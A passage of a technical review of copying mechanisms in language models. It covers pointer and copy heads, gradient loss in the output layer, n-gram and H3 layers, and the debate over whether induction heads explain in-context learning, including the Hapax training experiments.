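| Context partition | 16.25 | 16.71 |
| Pointer score added to the logit | 16.19 | 16.54 |
| Separate gate, as in the pointer-generator | 15.94 | 16.20 |
| Shared softmax, as in CopyNet | 15.88 | 16.09 |
| "Copy" entry as gate, no sink | 15.87 | 16.10 |
| "Copy" entry as gate, with sink | 15.85 | 16.02 |

With full attention, the context partition gained 0.09 points, while the pointers with a gate or shared softmax gained 0.40 to 0.49. So when a model has a pointer throughout training, most of the benefit does depend on pointing. The design that adds its pointer score to a logit, as an induction head does, gained much less than those that add probability. But it also differs from them in other ways, such as averaging the vectors of a word's earlier occurrences, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding to a logit.

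The choice between a separate gate and a shared softmax made little difference here. Godey and Artzi say they chose the "copy" entry mainly for convenience. This entry shows how much weight the model gives to copying before the pointer has computed anything, so a program generating text can often skip the pointer. The sink lowered perplexity by about 0.3 points when attention covered only 32 tokens, but had no effect with windows of 512 tokens or more.

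### Fewer induction heads and better copying

To see how the copy head affected the rest of the network, Godey and Artzi used a test from Olsson and colleagues. They gave each 1.7-billion-parameter model a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and counted an attention head as an induction head if it put more than 0.3 of its attention, on average, on the correct token in the first copy. They did not count the copy head itself.

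On a sequence of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens, the ordinary models had 13 to 15 induction heads out of 768 attention heads, while the models with a copy head had 4. In the models with a copy head, most of the induction behaviour was usually in a single head with sharply focused attention.

They still copied better. With full or hybrid attention, they predicted the repeat almost perfectly at every length tested, while the ordinary models got worse as the sequences grew. At 2,048 tokens, the ordinary full-attention model had a loss of 13.8 nats on the repeat. A uniform guess over the vocabulary would have scored 10.8, so the model was concentrating its probability on wrong tokens. The text was only half as long as those in its training.

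Godey and Artzi conclude that the copy head takes over work that ordinary models spread across many heads. The counts support this, but the 0.3 threshold leaves out heads that each contribute a little, and the researchers did not remove the remaining induction heads to test whether copying still depended on them.

### Why the pointer does not supply the one-step shift

To continue A B C A with B, the pointer has to choose position 2, because it outputs the token at the position it chooses. Its query comes from the state at the second A, and the key at position 2 comes from the state at B. Nothing in the formula connects the two. If each key held only its own position's token, and a match scored 5 and a mismatch 0, the query A would match positions 1 and 4, and the pointer would copy A with a probability of 0.99.

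For the pointer to copy B, the state at position 2 must also record that the previous token was A. An earlier layer must write this there, as a previous-token head does, and it must still be there at the last layer in a form that $W_K$ can extract. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can do the induction head's matching, but the model still needs the previous-token head.

Alternatively, an induction head in the transformer may already have found B and written it into the state at the second A. The query can then be B, which matches the key at position 2 even if that key holds no record of the preceding token. In that case the pointer does only the last step, turning a vector back into a token. The fall in the number of induction heads suggests that the pointer usually does the matching itself, but the one sharp head that tends to remain could serve this second route. Godey and Artzi counted induction heads but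 not previous-token heads, so their results don't show how much of the copying each route does.

The neural cache has the shift built in but did not improve the same transformers, while a pointer that had to learn the shift did. The lack of a built-in shift was therefore not what limited these models.

### Loss of training signal in the output layer

Godey and Artzi attribute most of the gain to training. During training, each logit receives a correction, or gradient, equal to the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if it is the correct token. The rest of the network receives these corrections only after they have passed backwards through the output layer. If $W$ is the matrix of output vectors and $g$ the list of corrections, then

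$$z = W h, \qquad g_h = W^\top g$$

The 135-million-parameter model has 49,152 entries in $g$ but only 576 in $g_h$, so many different patterns of correction reach the network as the same signal, and some cancel out completely. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) splits the corrections of several well-known language models into a part that gets through and a part that cancels. The part that cancels had 95% to 99% of the length of the whole. The two parts are at right angles, so their lengths don't add up to 100%, and the surviving part is larger than these figures suggest. If the lost part has 99% of the length, the surviving part has $\sqrt{1 - 0.99^2}$, or about 14%.

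The copy head gives gradients a second path back into the model. Its softmax has one entry per earlier position rather than one per vocabulary token, so it compresses the gradient much less. In the small model, it preserved up to 85% of the gradient norm near the start of a text.

Godey and Artzi tested this explanation by blocking the second route. They kept the copy head but stopped its corrections from reaching the rest of the network. The loss then fell by 0.008 nats, compared with 0.031 with a normal copy head. Copying's average share of a prediction dropped from 9% to 4%.

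This is good evidence that the benefit depends on training the network through the copy head, but it does not show that less compression is the reason. Blocking the corrections also prevents the network from learning to keep the preceding token in its final states, which the pointer needs to find its match. Without suitable keys, a pointer would do badly even if the output layer lost no signal. The models with a copy head also made better predictions where the gate was almost closed, which favours a broader effect. However, this improvement may have come from attention heads that no longer had to copy and were free for other work.

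The second test removed the bottleneck. Godey and Artzi trained models on single bytes, with a vocabulary of 257 entries and hidden states of length 576, so the output layer cancels no part of the corrections. As the explanation predicts, the copy head no longer helped. The loss was 0.6908 nats per byte without it and 0.6918 with it, even though the model still took about 11% of its predictions from copying. But switching to bytes also makes copying less valuable, because 2,048 bytes hold only about 500 tokens' worth of text, and the rest of a word is often easy to guess after its first few letters.

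The third test used an artificial language in which every sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol. With a vocabulary of 512,000 symbols, the ordinary model's accuracy was only 34%, while the model with a copy head solved the task at every vocabulary size. This is the weakest of the three tests because a text such as A A A A contains only one symbol. The pointer gives the right answer wherever it attends, so the model only has to learn to open the gate.

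There is also dispute about why ordinary models fail at this task. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, points out that a sequence of 64 identical symbols contains 64 predictions but only one example. In the largest version of the task in "Lost in Backpropagation", each symbol would appear in only about five sequences:

$$\frac{41{,}000{,}000}{64 \times 131{,}072} \approx 4.9$$

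Murugan tested the effect in a small model that had to learn a fixed partner for each symbol. The model saw every symbol 128 times in both conditions, but its accuracy was 100% when these were 128 separate examples and 26.6% when they were two sequences of 64. A shortage of examples can thus produce the same kind of failure without any change in the output layer.

Murugan's main experiment concerns the bottleneck itself. In "Lost in Backpropagation", Godey and Artzi had trained models of about 2 billion parameters with output layers restricted to between 32 and 4,096 dimensions. The least restricted model reached the most restricted one's final loss 16 times faster. But this restriction also limits which predictions a model can make. Murugan restricted only the corrections sent back, not the predictions. In a model with 2.26 million parameters, halving the number of dimensions this way raised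 the loss by 0.06 nats, compared with 0.18 when the restriction also applied to the predictions. Much of the harm in the earlier experiment may therefore have come from the limit on predictions.

Murugan also notes that the part of the corrections that cancels still trains the output vectors. Removing that part from the output vectors' training raised the loss of an even smaller model by 0.63 nats. The article doesn't address the copy head, since it appeared two months before the copy-head study, and its models are hundreds of times smaller than those of Godey and Artzi. It does show that a large loss of signal is not necessarily harmful.

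### Building in the match or the shift

Other researchers have built parts of the induction head into the architecture. For *In-Context Language Learning* (2024), Akyürek, Wang and colleagues first looked for induction in transformers trained on artificial languages. Each text contained strings from a new random grammar, which the model had to infer from them. In one eight-layer transformer with a single head per layer, two early heads attended to the previous token. Together they let each position record the two tokens before it, and a later head attended to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the two most recent tokens.

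The researchers then fixed this pattern by hand. Their n-gram head attends equally to every earlier position that comes just after a copy of the last $n$ tokens:

$$A_{ij} \propto \mathbb{1}\big[x_{i-k} = x_{j-1-k} \ \text{ for } k = 0, \dots, n-1\big], \qquad \operatorname{out}_i = W_1 h_i + W_2 \sum_{j < i} A_{ij}\, h_j$$

In A B C A with $n = 1$, the only such position is 2, which holds B. The designers fix the match and the shift, and training determines what the head writes. Godey and Artzi's copy head instead has a learned match and a fixed output.

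Akyürek and colleagues replaced two layers of 340-million-parameter language models with sets of n-gram heads of about the same size and trained them on 7 billion tokens. The RetNet and GLA architectures carry information forward in a fixed-size state instead of attending to every earlier token.

| Architecture | Ordinary perplexity | With n-gram heads for $n$ = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16.96 | 15.82 |
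| RetNet | 16.55 | 15.86 |
| GLA | 15.65 | 15.24 |

The transformer gained the most, although it was the only one of the three architectures that could have learned such heads with its own attention. The short training may explain part of this. Olsson and colleagues' transformers formed their induction heads between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, so a model that has them from the start has a considerable advantage in a run of 7 billion. Longer matches also helped. In GLA, heads that matched only one token lowered perplexity by 0.11, while the full set lowered it by 0.41.

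Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, built the shift into a state-space model, another architecture with a state of fixed size. Existing models of this kind were poor at induction. On a test that asked for the token after an earlier marker, two of them scored 35.6% and 6.8%, while attention scored 100%. The researchers designed a layer called H3 to close the gap. It computes queries, keys and values as attention does, but delays the keys before combining them with the values. In the simplest case the delay is one position, and the layer's memory is

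$$S_i = \sum_{j \le i} k_{j-1}\, v_j^\top, \qquad \operatorname{out}_i = q_i^\top S_i$$

After A B C A, the memory holds the pairs A→B, B→C and C→A. With one-hot vectors, the query A retrieves B. The delay performs the function of a previous-token head, much like smeared keys. The layer keeps several recent keys and learns how much weight to give each, so the length of the delay is partly learned.

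H3 scored 100% on the induction test. On ordinary web text, models of about 125 million parameters reached a perplexity of 21.0 with H3, against 24.0 and 24.9 for the two older designs and 20.6 for a transformer. Replacing two of the 12 H3 layers with attention lowered this to 19.6. One of the older designs reached 19.8 with the same two attention layers, so the built-in shift improved perplexity by only about 0.2 points once a model had a little attention.

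### Larger models

The largest model that Godey and Artzi trained with a copy head had 1.7 billion parameters. They also built versions with 9 and 30 billion parameters, but only to measure time and memory. At those sizes the copy head changed training speed by less than 1%, so its overhead is no obstacle to a larger test.

It is less clear whether the benefit would last in larger models. With full attention, the reduction in perplexity was 3.1% at 135 million parameters and 1.2% at 1.7 billion, although the larger model also trained on ten times as much text. Chang and colleagues also found smaller gains in the larger GPT-2. If the bottleneck explanation is right, the benefit should shrink somewhat, because larger models usually have longer hidden states, and in "Lost in Backpropagation" the output layer lost less of the signal as hidden states grew longer. But raising the limit on the output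 layer from 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions still improved the models in that study.

Much larger models still have trouble copying. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that even leading models fail to reproduce some strings that fit easily within their context windows. They attribute this to how transformers encode position, which, according to the summary *Frontier Models Struggle to Copy*, favours finding the next token by matching the last few instead of keeping track of the place in the source. They propose arranging text in a grid, so that a model can copy by moving a fixed number of columns. A copy head might not solve this problem, because its scores contain no term for position and it too has to rely on what the hidden states record about position. It copied the random sequences almost perfectly, but these are an easy case because they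 rarely contain the same run of tokens twice.

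## Are induction heads a rediscovery?

A sceptic could argue that the induction head is an old idea under a new name. Researchers had been building copying components since 2014, and by 2019 several groups had seen ordinary attention models copy without them. The argument below is a reconstruction from those earlier papers, not the published case of a particular critic. It has four premises:

1. Researchers already knew the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B], both as a test and as something that trained models do.
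2. Earlier designs already followed the rule by finding a match, moving one step on and copying.
3. Models had already learned to copy in ordinary training, without a copy module.
4. The 2022 paper that made induction heads widely known does not discuss the earlier copying components.

The sceptic concludes that the induction head added little except terminology.

### The citation record

The fourth premise is true. None of the 51 references in Olsson and colleagues' paper is to pointer networks, CopyNet, the pointer-generator or the neural cache. Their related work section does briefly discuss attention in tasks that resemble translation. They write that they know of nothing in earlier work as general as the translating head they found, but that some reported attention patterns seem similar "in retrospect". In translation and speech recognition, attention often falls on the item the model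 is about to translate or transcribe, and they cite Bahdanau and colleagues' translation model and a 2015 speech recognizer called Listen, Attend and Spell as examples.

Olsson and colleagues also explain why the resemblance to translation is hard to see. Charts of attention in an encoder-decoder model usually label each row with the word that the decoder writes at that step. Suppose the source is A B C and the decoder, having written A, attends to B as it writes B. The chart shows B attending to B, which looks like simple word matching. If the row were labeled with the decoder's latest input instead, it would show A attending to the word after A, as an induction head would.

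Elhage and colleagues are more explicit in the 2021 paper, writing that most of their mathematical observations about transformers are not new. Their most striking example is a paper by Dong and colleagues, who had already split an attention network into the same set of paths while studying what such networks can express. Elhage and colleagues see their own contribution as using this mathematics to reverse-engineer models. They write that earlier studies of attention heads described attention patterns, while they wanted an "end-to-end mechanistic account". This answers the charge that they had only restated known mathematics or known attention patterns, but it doesn't address earlier copying components such as pointer networks, which were neither.

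The citations may be missing partly because the work came from different research communities. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that research on the inner workings of neural networks began separately in fields such as language processing and computer vision, and that researchers often treated related questions as separate lines of work. As a parallel case, they compare recent searches for circuits in language models to work from the 1990s that extracted finite-state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states, from recurrent networks. The Anthropic research grew out of a project on vision models, whereas the copying components came mostly from translation and summarization. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Olsson and colleagues cited several language-processing papers on attention heads.

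In 2019 Khandelwal and colleagues suggested that transformers may learn to do the neural cache's lookups with their own attention, which is close to predicting the induction head. Because of the omission, a reader of the 2022 paper would not learn of this suggestion, or that the cache was already available as a standard of comparison.

But a paper can add to earlier work without citing it. Whether the Anthropic researchers added anything depends on which part of their finding is in question: the copying behaviour, the algorithm, the circuit in the weights, its appearance in ordinary training, or its use to explain in-context learning.

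### The behaviour and the algorithm

The behaviour of induction heads was not new, since Graves and colleagues had tested networks on the same rule in 2014. CopyNet could also already copy arbitrary items, including random strings it had never seen, instead of relying on stored word pairs.

Olsson and colleagues proposed a looser form of the rule, [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* only resembles A and B\* only resembles B. For example, A\* and B\* could be neighbouring words in an English sentence, and A and B their French equivalents. Each half of this rule had a precedent, since the neural cache matched similar contexts and translation models with attention wrote the equivalent of a source word. The earlier work did not show that one component both followed this looser rule and copied exactly, as some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model did.

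The second premise, about the algorithm, is also mostly true, because the neural cache and CopyNet's selective read roughly match the two known versions of the induction head.

A list of possible algorithms doesn't show which one a given network uses. A transformer could copy by shifting the keys, shifting the query or keeping count of positions, and the copying alone doesn't show which. Elhage and colleagues identified the algorithm in their two-layer models by examining the weights. So the algorithm had precedents, but the finding that transformers learn it did not follow from them.

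### The circuit in the weights

Previous-token heads, which are half of the circuit, were already familiar. Olsson and colleagues write that researchers widely accepted that these heads form in many transformer language models, and cite two 2019 studies that had described them by where they attend. The connection between a previous-token head and a later head that uses its output was new.

An induction head's attention pattern shows that it has found the right token, but not that it relied on a previous-token head to do so. Elhage and colleagues argue that someone who missed this dependence would completely misunderstand what the previous-token head is for.

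They suggest that methods based on gradients might miss it too. Such methods measure how much a small change in one part of a network would affect the result. For an attention weight $A$ and the score $s$ that produces it,

$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial s} = A(1 - A)$$

With an attention weight of 0.5, this is 0.25. With the weight of 0.98 from the earlier worked example, it is about 0.02, less than a tenth as much. The more strongly the head attends to B, the less a gradient-based method attributes to the key that made it attend there, and so to the A recorded in that key.

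An account of the weights also predicts that an ordinary one-layer transformer can't follow the rule, that smeared keys should make it possible, and that certain matrices should have mostly positive eigenvalues. Experiments confirmed all three predictions. Earlier observations that models could copy without a copy module gave no reason to expect a difference between one layer and two.

The end-to-end account covers only a small part of what people now call induction heads. It applies to two-layer models without feedforward layers, and even there the simplest version leaves some of the heads' behaviour unexplained. Elhage and colleagues note that feedforward layers hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They expected their method to explain less than the remaining third, because many attention heads also interact with those layers. In large models, researchers usually identify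 induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, which again describes attention patterns and outputs. The claim to have found a new circuit is therefore strongest for the small models, because researchers traced the weights there.

### Its appearance in ordinary training

The third premise is true as well, since translation models and summarizers had learned to copy without a copy module. The more general idea that networks form interpretable parts without being trained to is also older than induction heads. Barez and colleagues describe studies from 2015 and 2016 in which researchers inspected recurrent networks one neuron at a time and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length, although nobody had trained the networks to do so.

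Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic linked induction heads to a sudden change during training. They believe this is the first explanation of such a change in terms of a network's internal mechanism. Some of their evidence comes from comparing two sets of changes in a model's loss. They measured how the loss on each of 10,000 tokens changed from just before to just after the period in which induction heads form. They then removed one head at a time and measured how the loss on the same tokens changed.

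A small example shows how the comparison works. Suppose there are only three tokens, and the sudden change in training lowers their losses by 0.6, 0.8 and 0. Suppose that removing a head then raises them by 0.3, 0.4 and 0. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives

$$(-0.6)(0.3) + (-0.8)(0.4) + (0)(0) = -0.5$$

Olsson and colleagues got negative values for induction heads, meaning that removing these heads partly undid the change. The heads therefore affected many of the same predictions that had improved when they formed. This is better evidence than the timing alone, though it comes only from small models.

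### The claim about in-context learning

Of the claims about induction heads, the claim that they explain in-context learning has the least precedent in the earlier copying literature, and later experiments have weakened it the most. Researchers designed copy modules to handle unknown words, write more accurate summaries or lower perplexity. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, together with heads that follow the looser rule, might account for most of the in-context learning in large transformers.

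They called the case relatively strong but not conclusive, and rated their own evidence for each kind of model:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with feedforward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute something | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

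"Causal" evidence comes from changing a model and observing the effect, while "correlational" evidence shows only that two things occur together. The boldest claim, that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning in large models, has the weakest support because the evidence for it is correlational.

Olsson and colleagues also reported work that fits the hypothesis badly. O'Connor and Andreas had found in some experiments that keeping only the nouns in the earlier text could improve predictions, although this breaks up most of the sequences an induction head could continue. Olsson and colleagues replied that the improvement was small and appeared only when the models had trained on the altered text.

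#### Two meanings of in-context learning

Much of the later disagreement arises because "in-context learning" has two meanings. One is that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. The other, which has received more attention, is that a model can do a task after seeing a few examples of it, such as writing "Cairo" when given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". Olsson and colleagues chose the first meaning because it is more general, and measured it by comparing the loss on the 50th and 500th tokens. They acknowledged that this measure can't isolate particular abilities.

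In Olsson and colleagues' own results, a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters had nearly the same score after induction heads had formed. The large model was better at predicting tokens everywhere in the text, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measure begins. Olsson and colleagues found this strange and suggested that the same improvement may be harder for a large model because it starts from a lower loss. Even so, a measure that barely separates these two models is unlikely to reveal much about their ability to learn tasks from examples.

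According to *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025), Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested the connection directly. The difference in loss between early and late tokens depended strongly on induction heads but poorly predicted performance on tasks with examples. Removing induction heads also harmed those tasks less than removing function vector heads, which carry information about what the task is. Yin and Steinhardt found that some heads behaved like induction heads early in training and later became function vector heads. Induction heads might therefore matter as a stage in training, even if the finished model depends more on other heads.

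#### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues investigated whether models need this stage. They trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same 40 billion tokens. One was an ordinary model. For the other, which they called Hapax, they ignored the loss on every token that completed a pair already present in the text. In symbols, the ignored positions are

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

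In the text A B C A B C, the second B and the second C are in this set, because the pairs A B and B C have occurred before. The second A is not, because the pair C A has not occurred before. The model still reads all the tokens, but it is not trained to predict those in the set, which made up 31.7% of the training data. An induction head probably could not predict all of them correctly, because some follow a token that has had several different successors.

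The change greatly reduced copying. On repeated sequences of random tokens, the Hapax model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. On tasks with the answer in the prompt, such as picking the first word from "pen cloud window", the Hapax model did worse on 23 of the 24 that showed a statistically significant difference. On tasks where the answer was not in the prompt, it did better on 13 of the 21 that differed significantly. The table gives some of the accuracies after five examples.

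| Task | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Present to past tense | 54.6% | 78.8% |
| Singular to plural | 62.0% | 77.1% |
| Capitalize the first letter | 38.5% | 68.6% |
| Topic of a news story | 34.5% | 7.4% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 64.1% | 15.8% |
| Musician to instrument | 23.7% | 1.4% |

The Hapax model did badly on tasks with only a few possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative". Copying helps on these tasks because the right answer often appears among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues removed every example that contained the right answer, the Hapax model did better than the ordinary model on 24 of 25 tasks. This test puts the ordinary model at a disadvantage, because any answer it copies from the examples must be wrong.

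Besides removing the reward for copying, Hapax training also rewards the model for avoiding it. After A B C A, the next token can count towards the loss only if it is not B, because B would complete a repeated pair. The model can therefore lower its loss by learning to avoid B. Şahin and colleagues saw signs of this when the model became worse at repeating ordinary text as training went on. Avoiding repetition would help with a list of countries and capitals, where no capital appears twice, so it could explain part of the Hapax model's lead. But it can't explain how the model knows that the capital of Egypt is Cairo, so it doesn't undermine the main result that a model can learn such tasks from examples even when training strongly discourages copying.

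The experiment also explains the sudden improvement that Olsson and colleagues had observed. On their measure, the Hapax model did much worse than the ordinary model, and its score declined during training. When Şahin and colleagues repeated the measurement using only tokens that copying could not predict, the Hapax model scored slightly higher, and it improved gradually instead of in a jump. The jump in the original measure therefore seems to reflect exact copying, which is common enough in ordinary text to strongly affect the average loss.

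The looser rule is harder to exclude. Hapax training ignores only exact repetitions, so a model can still learn from similar ones. For example, "National" with and without a space before it are different tokens with almost the same meaning. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained a third model in which two tokens counted as the same if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was above 0.3. Its accuracy on repeated random tokens was 89% lower than the ordinary model's. It also did worse on 18 of the 24 tasks that required a new answer and showed a significant difference between the two models.

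This could mean that inexact matching is important for those tasks. But the stricter rule removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss, and a model that learns from less than half of its data might do worse anyway. Translation was an exception, with the third model beating both others in all but one language. Şahin and colleagues think this is because words in different languages usually have a similarity below 0.3, so cross-language pairs remained in the training signal. The experiment doesn't settle whether in-context learning depends on the looser rule, which was the more ambitious part of the 2022 hypothesis.

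#### Training with extra copying

If induction heads were the main source of in-context learning, giving a model more practice at copying might improve its in-context learning. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this by adding short artificial passages to the training data. For some models, each passage had 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, a passage preceded half of the ordinary texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Other models got passages that repeated the tokens in reverse order, or a mixture of the two kinds. The models had 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and models of the same size used the same amount of computation.

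Training on the added passages increased the activity of induction heads but barely improved the models' abilities. On standard tests with a few examples, the best 1-billion-parameter model trained with added passages averaged 24.3, compared with 24.2 for the one trained only on ordinary text. The model trained only on ordinary text did best at this size on a set of simpler tasks, such as changing capital letters or choosing an item from a list. These simpler tasks are the more informative test because models this small probably do no better than chance on many of the standard questions.

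Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer, presumably no more than one head per layer, since even the largest model had only 24. This hurt performance on tasks with examples more than removing the same number of heads at random, and the drop was largest in the models trained only on ordinary text. Those models seem to have relied on a few important induction heads, whereas extra practice spread the same work over many interchangeable ones. A high score on a test for induction heads therefore doesn't show how much a model depends on them.

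These removals test what a finished model relies on, so they don't contradict the Hapax result, which is about what a model can learn to do without. A model that has induction heads from early in training may come to use them for tasks that another model would learn to do differently. The choice of tasks also matters, because Sabry and Belz included some where the answer is in the prompt, and copying helps any model with those. Sabry and Belz also cite a 2025 study by Crosbie and Shutova, in which removing a small share of induction heads substantially reduced the benefit of examples on abstract pattern tasks, by up to about 32%.

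Models trained on the backward passages still scored close to zero on a test for anti-induction heads, while induction heads formed even in models trained without any artificial passages. This agrees with Veitsman and colleagues' finding that pretraining favours the token after a match. However, Sabry and Belz measured these scores at the end of training, when the data no longer included the artificial passages. The models may have learned to copy backwards and then lost the ability because it was of little use on ordinary text.
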